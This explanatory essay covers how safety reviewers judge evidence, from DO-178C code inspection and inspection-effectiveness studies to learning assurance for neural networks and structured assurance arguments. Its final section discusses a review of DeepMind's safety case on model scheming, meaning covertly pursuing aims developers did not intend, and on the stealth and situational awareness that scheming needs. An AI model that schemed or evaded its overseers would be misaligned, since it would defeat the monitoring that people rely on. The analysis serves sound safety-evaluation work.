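# What replaces human inspection when reviewers cannot read the evidence in a safety case

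## How safety reviewers read evidence, and how much they find

A safety case is a document in which the developer or operator of a system argues from evidence that it is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of offshore oil platforms in British waters have had to write one since the early 1990s, under a rule introduced after fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform and killed 167 people. Builders and operators of nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft write them too. A safety case starts with a claim, for instance that a reactor will shut down whenever its coolant pressure drops too far. The author splits this claim into smaller ones and supports each one with test reports, calculations, drawings and records.

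A reviewer is a person who judges this evidence without having built the system. Some reviewers work for the developer, in a department apart from the design team. Others work for the regulator or for outside firms, and these groups overlap. The FAA, which regulates civil aviation in the United States, addresses its order on software approval to its own certification staff and to "persons designated by the administrator", many of whom are engineers employed by the manufacturer. Reviewers also vary in how much they read. A regulator may sample a small part of the code or have specialists analyse all of it, as happened with the protection software of the Sizewell B reactor in England.

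Much of safety review is inspection, which means finding faults by reading a design, a model or code rather than running it. Aviation is the best example, because its standard sets out in detail what a reviewer must read and what to compare it with.

### One function under DO-178C

Developers of airliner software usually show that they have met a fixed list of objectives rather than write a free-form safety argument. The objectives come from DO-178C, a standard that the American industry body RTCA published in 2011 and that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic accept. The reasoning for why meeting them makes a program safe is mostly unwritten. The objectives grow stricter with the harm a failure could do, from level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to level A, where it could destroy the aircraft. The material under review includes the requirements, the architecture, the source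 code, the executable code and the tests, according to *A Fresh Take on DO-178C Software Reviews*, an article by AdaCore, which sells programming tools for such projects.

An invented but ordinary example is the function that raises the ground spoilers, panels on top of the wing that destroy lift after touchdown and press the wheels onto the runway. Raising them in the air could bring the aircraft down, so the function belongs to level A. Its high-level requirement is to extend the spoilers within half a second once both main landing gears carry weight and both thrust levers are at idle. Designers turn this into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. For example, the weight signal must hold for 100 milliseconds before the software accepts it, and if the two sensors on one leg disagree, the software must treat the aircraft as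 airborne. A programmer then writes perhaps forty lines of code from these requirements.

At every step a reviewer compares the new document with the one before it. A reviewer comparing the high-level requirement with the description of the whole aircraft may ask what should happen in a crosswind, when one wheel touches down two seconds before the other. A reviewer of the code may ask whether the timer counts in milliseconds or in processor cycles. Developers also record which requirement each piece of code serves, and which code serves each requirement. At level A someone other than the author has to do most of this checking.

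Suppose the programmer, remembering an earlier aircraft, has added a line that also extends the spoilers whenever the airspeed falls below 60 knots. A reviewer who traces that line back finds no requirement for it. Someone then either removes the line or writes the requirement and works out its dangers, such as a faulty airspeed sensor causing the spoilers to extend in flight.

The tests are based on the requirements, not the code, and a tool records which parts of the code they run. For level A, the tests must run every line and also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The spoiler decision has four conditions (two gears and two levers), which makes 16 combinations, but five tests are enough, one with all four conditions true and four with a different condition false each time. If no test shows that the 60-knot condition can change the outcome, the team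 has to explain why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. So even if the first reviewer overlooked the extra line, the coverage check gives a second reviewer a reason to look at it.

In this chain, reading the code lets reviewers tie each line to the reason it exists. It also exposes behaviour that nobody asked for, which tests based on the requirements are not designed to look for. Reviewers can also judge whether the tests were adequate. If they can see that the code has a single threshold at 100 milliseconds, they can accept one test on either side of it as representing every other duration. A reviewer who finds a fault by reading also knows where it is, while a tester who sees a wrong output still has to find the cause.

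The chain does not produce a numerical measure of correctness. DO-178C, as quoted by AdaCore, states that "reviews provide a qualitative assessment of correctness". The standard also states that meeting the objectives of a software level does not imply any failure rate. Evidence of how often reviewers miss problems has to come from outside aviation, from experiments that software engineers have run on ordinary commercial code.

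### How much inspection finds

Engineers often say that inspection finds 50 to 90 percent of the faults in a document, but the evidence for this figure is weaker than its frequent use suggests. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) reports it as a claim made by others and cites two earlier works, one of them Gilb and Graham's handbook of software inspection. Robert Glass writes in a Communications of the ACM column that inspections can find 90 percent of errors before anyone runs a test, and he credits this to "plenty of studies" without naming one.

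Any such percentage depends on the total number of faults present, which nobody knows on a real project. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) could count the faults that reviewers at Lucent Technologies found, but not the ones they missed. They explain that the most accurate way to estimate the total is to follow the code through testing and years of use and add up the faults that appear. Even then, some faults may never appear, and leaving them out of the total makes the inspection look more effective than it was.

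Laitenberger and colleagues got round the difficulty with planted flaws, which are faults put in on purpose to measure how many a review will find. Their readers were 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, and the material was six modules from the company's running products, each 375 to 915 lines long. Someone who knew the code well planted faults in each module, of the kind that testing usually finds and a compiler does not. When readers found a real fault that nobody had planted, the researchers added it to the list, and the final count was 8 to 16 faults per module.

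Every developer read one module with a checklist of 27 questions and another in the role of a tester or an analyst. A tester makes up test cases and works through them mentally. An analyst writes down what each function does and compares the result with the specification (the written statement of what the component must and must not do). The researchers then pooled the faults found by two developers at a time. On average, a pair found between 58 and 78 percent of the faults, depending on the run and the method. Pairs found more with role-based reading in all three runs, although in one run the difference was small enough to be chance.

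These figures are respectable, but the conditions were easy. The modules were short, the specification was deliberately free of faults, and there was no time limit. Even so, results varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 14 to 21 percentage points. A pair one standard deviation below an average of 70 percent would have missed nearly half of the faults. Together, the pairs that used the role-based method found every fault in three modules and all but one in the other three. Readers could therefore detect almost all of these faults, although any particular pair missed a good share of them.

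The most careful measurement of single readers is an older study, *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985). In it, 32 professional programmers from NASA and one of its contractors, and 42 advanced students, looked for 34 known faults in four small programs. Each person worked alone and used three methods in turn, each on a different program. As code readers, they had the specification and a listing without comments. They worked out what each short stretch of code computed, combined the pieces into an account of the whole program, and compared that with the specification. As functional testers, they chose inputs from the specification and never saw the code. As structural testers, they used the code to write tests until all or nearly all of its statements had run.

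The professionals found the largest share of a program's faults by reading, 16 percentage points more than the average for the two kinds of testing (95 percent confidence interval about 10 to 22 points). Of the two groups of students, one did equally well by reading and by functional testing, and no method stood out in the other.

A side result matters more for safety cases than the ranking does. Basili (1997), in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies*, recalls that the code readers correctly believed they had found about half of the faults, while the functional testers wrongly believed they had found nearly all of them. In the original data, the readers' estimates of their success correlated with their actual success at 0.79, while the functional testers' estimates were unrelated to theirs. Readers seem to have some sense of what they have left unexamined. Afterwards, more than 90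 percent of the participants still thought that functional testing had worked best.

Some reported figures for a single reader are lower. Glass gives 26 percent, from a 1990 talk by Basili, and 33 percent, from a talk by Kelly at the same meeting. The 26 percent needs care, because in Basili's 1997 article the same number measures the overlap between two readers. Two developers had read all the code of a 40,000-line NASA ground-support system, and only 26 percent of the faults appeared on both their lists. Each reader could therefore have found far more than a quarter of the faults.

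A rough calculation shows how much more. Assume that the 26 percent is a share of all the faults the two found between them, and that they were equally good and worked independently. Each then found 63 percent of the joint list, since 63 plus 63 minus 26 makes 100. So each caught 26 of every 63 faults the other found, or about 41 percent. If that rate also holds for the faults neither reported, one reader finds 41 percent of all faults and the pair about 65 percent. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from tagged and recaptured fish. The result is well within the Bosch range, but it is probably too favourable, because faults that are hard for one reader tend to be hard for the next, which leaves more undetected than the overlap suggests.

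Porter and colleagues tried this kind of estimate on live code but had to abandon it because their reviewers so often found entirely different faults. Over 18 months, they randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each of 88 inspections of a new compiler. Teams of two found more faults than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than teams of two, although with so little overlap a third and fourth reviewer should have added something. Porter and colleagues point to the meetings where reviewers pooled their notes. Larger teams rejected a larger share of what their members had noted, perhaps including some real faults. The lack of overlap may be partly due to small numbers. The median inspection found 12 faults per thousand lines, and a typical unit had about 300 lines, so a whole team would find three or four faults, and two reviewers with one or two each would often have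 none in common.

Only 13 percent of the issues that these reviewers noted individually proved to be true faults. The rest were false alarms or matters of style and maintenance. A large number of review comments is therefore weak evidence that a review was thorough.

The averages across the literature are lower than any of these experiments would suggest. *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (2016) draws on 68 papers about testing, inspection and automatic analysis. Inspection found between 8.5 and 92.7 percent of faults, with a mean of 34 and a median of 30. Testing found about 50 percent on average, more than inspection, whereas Basili and Selby observed the opposite among professionals. The survey gives a single small experiment as much weight as an average over many, and it counts every kind of document reading as inspection, so the mean does not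 predict how much a particular review will find. The wide range is a more solid finding, and it contradicts the idea that an organisation will find 50 to 90 percent of faults merely by holding inspections.

How well an inspection works appears to depend mostly on the reviewers and the code. Porter and Votta report in *What Makes Inspections Work?* that the size of the code, its function and the identity of the reviewers explained 50 percent of the variation in the Lucent results. The process (the number of reviewers and teams, and the order in which they worked) explained 3 percent. Good reviewers are hard to choose in advance. In Basili and Selby's data, the correlation between years of professional experience and faults found was only 0.22.

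The evidence on reading methods is mixed. Besides the Bosch result, Porter and Votta describe an experiment with 48 graduate students and 21 professionals. Reviewers who each followed a procedure for one class of fault did better than those with checklists, who did no better than those with no guidance. But in *Analysis of Inspection Technique Performance*, Dieste, Fernández and colleagues combined the results of 48 experiments on requirements and design documents and found few clear differences between methods. The readers were students in 45 of those experiments, which limits what the results can show about certification engineers.

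How much reviewers find also depends on their motivation. After the 1985 experiment, the NASA laboratory made code reading part of its normal process, and the researchers were surprised to see very little effect on faults. They suspected that people read carelessly because they relied on testing to catch what they missed. In a further experiment that supported this suspicion, developers who knew they could not test afterwards read more effectively. This is a problem for safety cases built from many layers of checking, since each layer gives the people working on the others a reason to be less careful.

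On small pieces of code, a good reader working alone finds between about a third and a half of the faults, and a pair finds perhaps two thirds. If only the number of faults found matters, a substitute for inspection (any other source of confidence offered in its place) needs only to match that record. It is harder to replace a reader's ability to trace behaviour to its reasons and to judge fairly accurately how much is still unchecked.

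### Evidence that a reviewer cannot read

All of this assumes that the reviewer can read the evidence. Three quite different obstacles can prevent that, and discussions of AI safety often fail to distinguish them.

The parts of a neural network have no meaning to a reader. The network is a long series of multiplications and additions that a short, simple program carries out. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training. A reviewer can print the weights, but nothing on the page corresponds to a wheel sensor or a half-second limit, and a small change to one number may shift the output slightly for thousands of unrelated inputs. Such a network is a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written instructions. Its makers cannot read the weights any better than the regulator can, and more time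 would not help either of them.

Reviewers can understand any one page of the code that AI systems write, but there is too much of it to read in full. The inspections at Lucent took a median of 22 person-hours per thousand lines. At that rate, a million lines would take 22,000 person-hours, or some twelve years of one person's work. Glass's figure of 100 lines an hour gives a similar total for a team of two. AI coding agents can write a million lines in a small fraction of that time. Very long proofs raise the same problem. The computer-generated proof of the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem, from 2016, takes up about 200 terabytes. Reviewers can still read a random sample of such material, which gives an idea of how common faults are but will probably miss a single critical one.

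Sometimes reviewers could read the evidence, but its owner withholds it. The maker of a braking controller may refuse to show the source code to the car company that buys the part. An AI developer may black out the most informative measurements in a published safety report, arguing that they would help competitors or attackers. Someone with access has read the evidence, or could, so outsiders need either a reason to trust that person or an agreement that lets one of their own people read it. Getting either depends on contracts, law and money, not on progress in understanding neural networks.

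One product can present all three obstacles. For example, a company might sell access to a network, surround it with AI-written code, and keep its internal test results private. Identifying which obstacle a given substitute removes is still useful. A computer can check a long proof so that the reviewer doesn't have to read it all, but this doesn't help anyone interpret a network's weights. An outsider who signs a confidentiality agreement gains access to the network but finds its weights as unreadable as its makers do.

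### A network that locates the runway

A hypothetical neural network finds the runway in images from a camera in an airliner's nose during landing. For each image, it outputs the positions of the runway's corners, which other software uses to work out how far the aircraft is from the centreline. The network may fail in at most 1 landing in 10,000, where failing means giving a position outside a stated tolerance without warning.

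Each landing is one demand on the network, so engineers would write the target as a failure probability per demand of 0.0001. This is the chance that the network fails on a landing chosen at random from those it will handle in service, with their particular mix of airports, weather, light and dirt on the lens. This mix is called the operational profile. The target is lenient by aviation standards. For failures that would destroy an aircraft, regulators work with a limit of about one per billion flight hours, so nobody would let this network land an aircraft unaided.

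The process used for the spoiler function works for the network at first. The top requirement is easy to write and review, since it only has to say how accurately and how often the network must report the runway's corners, and under what conditions. The difficulty starts with the low-level requirements, which would have to describe what a runway looks like in enough detail for a programmer to code it without further questions. That description would have to cover worn paint, wet asphalt at sunset, snow on one half, and a parallel taxiway of nearly the same width. Engineers use a neural network because nobody can write this down. A collection of labelled images replaces the missing document, so a reviewer has no written description of a runway to compare the design with.

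The source code then passes review, which is misleading because the review doesn't show whether the network can tell a runway from a taxiway. The program that runs the network consists of a few loops that multiply and add. A reviewer can trace each line to a requirement such as "compute the weighted sum of the inputs", check it for overflow and timing, and pass it. But the network's ability to tell a runway from a taxiway depends on its weights, and reviewers cannot trace any weight to a requirement or any requirement to a particular group of weights.

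When reviewers can no longer trace, they also lose the ability to search for behaviour that nobody asked for. For example, the network might come to depend on the white numbers at the near end of a runway because most of its training images show them. The position it reports would then drift at an airfield that has resurfaced its runway but not yet repainted it. This fault is the counterpart of the 60-knot line in the spoiler code, but the reviewer has no line to find and delete. It will be discovered only if somebody thinks to test on an unpainted runway, or if an aircraft encounters one.

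Testers can still run the network on labelled images and count its errors, but they can no longer argue that a few tests stand for many. Functional testers divide the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, then test at the edges of each class. With ordinary software, a reviewer can read the code to confirm that it treats each class alike. Nobody can confirm this for a network that processes images of runways. The network may give different outputs for two pictures that look the same to a pilot, and it may succeed on an image taken at noon but fail on one taken five minutes later.

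The coverage check fails for the network because nearly every image sends the computation through the same loops, so a single photograph can exercise every line of the program and produce a perfect score. Even for conventional software, coverage was never strong evidence by itself. Basili and Selby's testers executed 97 percent of the statements on average, and the share a tester covered did not correlate with the number of faults the tester found. In DO-178C, coverage is useful mainly for identifying unexercised code, which gives a reviewer something to explain, but it identifies no such code in the network.

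Reviewers can still check other parts of the chain, including that the compiled program matches its source, that it runs in time on the aircraft's computer, and that the weights loaded on board are the ones that were tested. These checks establish that the aircraft carries the intended network, but not whether that network is any good. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis by a committee of the engineering society SAE, reaches a similar verdict on aviation standards as a whole and sets out to explain how and why the existing ones "cannot be reliably used" to certify AI. Aviation bodies have since begun to draft guidance for neural networks, in which checks on the training data and training process replace the low-level requirements and code review.

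## Checking the data and the training process

The substitute closest to existing aviation practice keeps the chain of documents but changes what they describe. Reviewers who cannot read a network instead read the requirements for its data, the records of its training and the plan for its tests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs for the EU, calls this learning assurance. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer quote the agency's definition in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. In short, developers systematically find and correct errors in the learning process until they are adequately confident that the component meets its requirements and copes with new inputs.

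EASA (2026) argued in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that a learned model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and the learning process behind it. A fault in the behaviour should therefore have a cause in the data or the training, where people can look for it.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements to code, and the right arm runs up from tests of small parts to tests of the whole. In a joint project that ended in March 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight-control software, added a second V for the learning process, which turned the diagram into a W. Their example was a camera system for landing guidance, much like the runway network. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps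 of the W and reports on a second project that worked out the later steps.

The first step is to write requirements for the component, including the conditions it must handle, which EASA calls the operational design domain. For the runway network, this could be a table listing distances of 300 metres to 5 kilometres from the runway, visibility above 3 kilometres, and a surface that is dry, wet or partly under snow. The operational profile also gives the frequency of each combination of conditions. In its March 2024 concept paper on what it expects from applicants, EASA wants specialists in both the aircraft system and the learned component to review the table for gaps. A reviewer who asks about worn or missing paint at this stage, before anyone has taken photographs, could prevent the network from depending on the white runway numbers.

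The team also writes requirements for the data, covering where the images come from, how sharp they are, how people label them, and how the team protects them from corruption. For the runway network, a requirement might be that labellers mark each corner to within two pixels and that a second person repeats a tenth of the labelling.

During data management, engineers collect, label and clean the images and divide them into three sets. They use the training images to adjust the weights and the validation images to compare candidate networks. They hold back the test images until they have chosen a network. EASA expects a record that traces each set back to its sources, and it expects every operation on the data to be reproducible.

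This step can create requirements that nobody planned. If an engineer crops the top third off every image to save computing time, the far end of the runway may fall outside the picture when the aircraft's nose is low. EASA wants developers to report such decisions to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. The crop resembles the 60-knot line in the spoiler code, but a reviewer can find the crop in a written record of what people did.

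Before training starts, the team writes down the type of network, the learning algorithm, the error measure that training will reduce, the method for setting the starting weights, and the performance it expects. Engineers then train and compare candidate networks until they choose one, which they run on the test images. They study its failures as well as its score, and the safety assessors receive both.

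The second half of the W covers moving the network to the aircraft. Engineers train networks on powerful computers, but the aircraft's computer is small, so they may convert the weights from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers and rewrite the program for a different processor. They then check that the installed network fits in memory, finishes in time and is still accurate enough. A separate check goes back over the data to confirm that they match the requirements and that the team used them correctly. Engineers then test the complete system by ordinary methods.

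### The four premises

To conclude from these records that the network is fit for use, a reviewer has to accept that the data cover the intended conditions, that the training was sound, that performance on the test images carries over to new ones, and that the installed network behaves like the trained one.

EASA suggests checking coverage by dividing the range of each condition into bands, treating every combination of bands as a cell, and counting the images in each cell. Ten conditions with five bands each make nearly ten million cells, so a million images would leave at least 89% of them empty. Some of the empty cells are impossible combinations, and an expert has to decide which of the others matter. The images are also less varied than their number suggests. A camera that takes ten pictures a second during the last minute of an approach produces 600 per landing, so a million images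 may come from fewer than 1,700 landings.

Counting also cannot reveal a condition that nobody put in the table. EASA concedes that it is impossible to list every background an image might contain. It cites the MLEAP research project, which concluded that judging completeness takes several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert work. Learning assurance therefore still relies on a reader to judge the table and the images.

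The images are easy to understand, but there are too many for a reviewer to look at them all. Checking 1,000 of a million at random gives a fair idea of the overall rate of labelling errors. But if the only 100 pictures of unpainted runways all have wrong labels, the reviewer has about a 90 percent chance of seeing none of them.

The objection to the premise about training is that a sound procedure can produce a bad network. A reviewer can confirm that the team used the algorithm it had named, kept to its settings and recorded every run. A network that locates runways by their painted numbers could pass all these checks, because that method reduces the error on the training images as well as a better one would. Training records let a reviewer trace the network back to its images and settings, but they do not connect its weights to its requirements.

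The premise that performance carries over depends heavily on how the team divided its images. For safety-related uses, EASA wants no image in the test set to appear in the training or validation set. That is not strict enough for video, because if engineers shuffle all the frames before dividing them, most test images will nearly match a training image taken a tenth of a second earlier. The network may then score well on the test and poorly at an airport it has never seen. Keeping all images of some airports out of training avoids this. A team can also make a test set unreliable by using it too often. If it tests twenty networks on the same images and picks the best, that network's score is partly due to luck. Cima and colleagues warn that developers must carefully control any testing of several models on the same set.

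EASA also asks for a mathematical limit on the difference between the error during development and the error in service. The classic limit in its concept paper comes from work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training images and d, the VC dimension, measures how many different patterns that type of network could fit. For neural networks, d grows at least roughly in line with the number of weights. Take a small network with d of one million, a million images, and δ of 0.001. The formula then guarantees only that the two error rates differ by less than 83 percentage points. To bring the gap below 0.0001, the runway target, the team would need more than two quadrillion images.

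EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large models unless there is an unreasonable amount of data. It leaves room for tighter limits in future and, for now, accepts limits that come from testing the finished model and do not depend on its size. Both kinds assume that the images are a representative, independent sample of those the network will process in use, so the limits are only as reliable as the data's coverage.

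The easiest premise to support is that the installed network matches the trained one. Engineers can run both on the same images and compare the outputs. This needs no labels, so they can use millions of images. Rounding the weights could still change the result on an image they did not compare. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers also cannot confirm the match by checking each software or hardware component separately, and have to assess the network once it is part of the larger system.

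### A trial on a simple task

*On the Feasibility of EASA Learning Assurance Objectives for Machine Learning Components* tests whether a developer could meet EASA's objectives on a problem far easier than finding runways. The test uses a neural network that imitates the International Geomagnetic Reference Field, a standard mathematical model of the Earth's magnetic field. This is a regression task, so the network outputs numbers rather than categories.

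The task avoids most of the difficulty with data. The inputs are a position and a date, so conditions such as weather or paint don't need to be described. The original model, which the network imitates, gives the right answer for any input, so it can produce exact labels without manual work. EASA makes an exception for networks that imitate an existing model and allows all their test data to come from that model.

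The researchers value the structure that EASA has given the subject, but they found important problems with some of the guidelines: ambiguous definitions, prohibitive computing requirements, and theoretical guarantees that are still very limited. They advise caution about general recommendations for trustworthy components.

Each of these problems would probably be worse for the runway network. If the wording of an objective is ambiguous for a task with a few numerical inputs, two reviewers are unlikely to agree on what it requires for photographs. The work required also grows steeply with the number of inputs. A grid with 1,000 steps for each of latitude, longitude, altitude and date has a trillion points, and an image has thousands of inputs or more. The weak guarantees matter most because they concern performance on new cases, the premise that reviewers are least able to judge from documents.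 Engineers can compare the magnetic field network with the original model at any point they choose, but no such model exists for runways.

Learning assurance may still be useful despite the trial, since a developer can keep good records and separate the test data without any theoretical guarantee. EASA had also recognised that its objectives needed practical methods. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announces the final report of MLEAP, a two-year project to find practical ways to show that data are representative, that performance carries over, and that models withstand disturbances.

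### Standards and rules in late 2026

No finished international standard for the process existed by late 2026. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have worked on one, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, since 2019 through a joint committee of companies, regulators and universities. A ballot that closed in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for a meeting with the FAA. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and worked examples to help developers apply the standard are due in June 2027.

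The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C, which excludes the two levels with the most serious failures. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's initial policy has the same limits, and that requirements are not relaxed just because a network is a small part of a larger system. The runway network could therefore qualify only for uses where a wrong position does limited harm, such as a display for a pilot who can see the runway.

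EASA is writing its own rules in parallel. It published a first proposal in November 2025, partly to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of its concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no human user present. These are harder cases, and the standard for the simplest ones is not yet complete.

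In the meantime, companies agree on the evidence with the regulator project by project. Collins Aerospace did this with the FAA for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. It submitted a description of the network and its intended conditions, an account of the data and training, and test results. Based on this evidence, the FAA approved a way of showing compliance. The example comes from Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins.

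### Whether following the process makes components safer

The most direct evidence would be a comparison of in-service failure rates between similar components developed with and without the process. For learned components, the process is too new to have a useful service record. Conventional airliner software has a long and very good record, but practically all of it went through the same kind of process, so there is no comparison group. People also read that code, and the aircraft had pilots and backup systems. Nobody can tell from the record how safe the aircraft would have been if people had not read the code.

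*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report written to inform the FAA, identifies the evidence that is relevant and necessary for approving a learned component. It does not specify how much evidence would be sufficient for a given level of danger.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report a related concern from the FAA, that ED-324 focuses on how developers build a network and not enough on the network they install. The FAA wants requirements for measurable properties of the installed model, such as its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Its list also includes data completeness, so the problem of empty cells and unlisted conditions would remain.

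SAE International and EUROCAE defend the draft as a cautious mixture of process and performance. Developers first set performance requirements for the whole system, which determine how good the data and the network must be. The number of objectives rises with the harm a failure could cause, and the draft cannot be used for anything above level C. These precautions are reasonable, but the level C cap only limits the damage from a bad network and doesn't show how often the process lets one through. The performance requirements are a better answer to the FAA, if someone measures whether the installed network meets them.

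Process evidence can also reveal faults that are almost impossible to detect from test results because they make the results look better. Its defenders could emphasize this more. For example, if frames from the same landings are in both the training and test sets, the network gets a high score, and rerunning the test will produce the same score. A reviewer can find the mistake in an afternoon by reading the record of how the team divided its images.

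A reviewer of the runway network could check the table of conditions to see whether anyone had considered unpainted runways, and the data records to see how many images of them the team had and from which airports. If the team had kept whole airports out of training, the reviewer would have reason to trust the test score as a measure of performance at unfamiliar airports. But none of these documents gives a failure probability per demand. To support the target of one failure in 10,000 landings, the developer still has to run the network on a large number of landings and count the failures.

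## Reviewing a structured safety argument

A developer with good training records and a good test score still has to explain why these make the network safe enough to use. The developer writes this reasoning down in the safety case, so a reviewer who cannot read the network can read the argument instead. The reviewer looks for faults in the argument rather than in code, such as a claim with no evidence or a claim about all weather that is supported only by tests in sunshine.

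### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the runway network fails in at most 1 landing in 10,000". Evidence is something a reviewer can examine. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to accept the claim. In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra describe how Adelard, a British safety consultancy, builds safety cases from these parts.

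Authors usually draw the result as a tree, in one of two notations. In Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), claims are ellipses, arguments are rounded boxes and evidence is a rectangle. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York, a claim is a "goal" in a rectangle, an argument is a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and evidence is a "solution" in a circle. GSN also has shapes for assumptions and for context, such as the list of conditions the network must handle. The two notations differ little in substance, although CAE guidance is stricter about including an argument between each item of evidence and the claim above it.

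For the runway network, the developer might argue that performance in the tests predicts performance in service. Three smaller claims would support this: that the network met its target in the tests, that the test landings had the same mix of airports, weather and light as landings in service, and that the installed network behaves like the tested one. Evidence for the first could be a report on 50,000 test landings without a failure.

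A reviewer challenges a structured safety argument with defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Defeaters can apply at any level of the argument tree.

| Level | In GSN | In CAE | Content | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Goal | Claim | The network fails in at most 1 landing in 10,000 | Trial flights have already produced three failures in 2,000 landings |
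| Reasoning | Strategy | Argument | Performance in the tests predicts performance in service | Airports will change their paint and lighting after the tests |
| Smaller claim | Goal | Claim | The test landings had the same mix of conditions as service | No test landing used a runway without painted numbers |
| Evidence | Solution | Evidence | Report on 50,000 landings without a failure | The report is about an earlier set of weights |

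A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in the safety argument or the evidence for it. A reviewer can raise one without understanding the model's weights, but someone has to think of it first, and the argument may not point to it. The developer can then answer with new evidence, narrow the claim, or leave the doubt standing and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

Real arguments are much larger. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) draws on two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control with 317 boxes and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider with 506. One person can read that much but may not read it well. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) warns that reviewers who have to extract the argument from a mass of documents may check its presentation rather than its content. Most reviewers also know the system far less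 well than its developers, and safety case authors often forget to explain what the developers take for granted.

### What Assurance 2.0 adds

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter way to build these arguments, partly in response to systems that depend on machine learning. Its goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion.

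Developers can also state the theory behind each method they use, including how the method works, the conditions it requires and the reasons to trust it. For statistical testing, the conditions would include that the test landings are a random sample from the operational profile and that the testers notice every failure. Reviewers can examine the theory thoroughly once, then check only whether its conditions hold in each new safety case. Without the theory, they have to guess why the developer thought 50,000 landings were enough.

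Authors and reviewers also search systematically for defeaters and record each one next to the part of the argument it affects, so a later reader can see which doubts the developer answered and how. Reviewers may also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case is inadequate.

Evidence must favour the claim over its rivals, not just agree with it. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, P(E | C) / P(E | not C), which compares how probable the evidence E would be if the claim C were true with how probable it would be if C were false. Suppose the claim is that the runway network relies on the whole outline of the runway, and the rival is that it relies on the painted numbers. The network would do well on ordinary photographs in either case, so the ratio is close to 1 and even many successes would hardly help to decide between them. Engineers could instead test it on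 a photograph with the numbers erased. If a network that uses the outline would succeed 95 percent of the time, and one that uses the numbers 20 percent of the time, a success is almost five times as likely under the claim. This calculation is difficult in practice because someone has to supply both percentages.

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge confidence from four perspectives: the soundness of the logic, the probability of the claims, the results of the search for defeaters, and the remaining risks.

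### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model with bad aims would need two abilities to cause severe harm inside the company: as much stealth as the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of itself and its surroundings. It then used Gemini's poor results on tests to argue that the model lacked at least one of these abilities, without trying to prove that its aims were good.

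*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) applied Assurance 2.0 to this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company, unlike the evaluator METR in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, co-invented Assurance 2.0, so this was not a neutral trial of the method.

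The reviewers praised DeepMind for being unusually open about its reasoning and for publishing its tests. But they could not tell whether the safety case was meant to support a decision to deploy the model or was a research exercise. The top claim was that the model "could not" cause severe harm even if misaligned, but the reasoning under it covered only harm through scheming. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold: a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

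DeepMind's description of the system was equally vague. "Internal deployment" could mean deployment within DeepMind alone or across Google, which has some 185,000 employees. DeepMind did not say whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools, memory and monitoring around it. The reviewers wrote their own description of the system, with 11 components, including the people who assign and check the model's work. They concluded that the tests covered only the language model. This matters because the other components can make up for what the model lacks. For example, a model with little awareness of its surroundings may find a description of them in its instructions.

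The public record lacked other material that an engineer would expect, including a structured list of hazards and a numerical target for risk. DeepMind expected the safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. During that time, its engineers would be working to improve planning and other useful skills that stealth also depends on.

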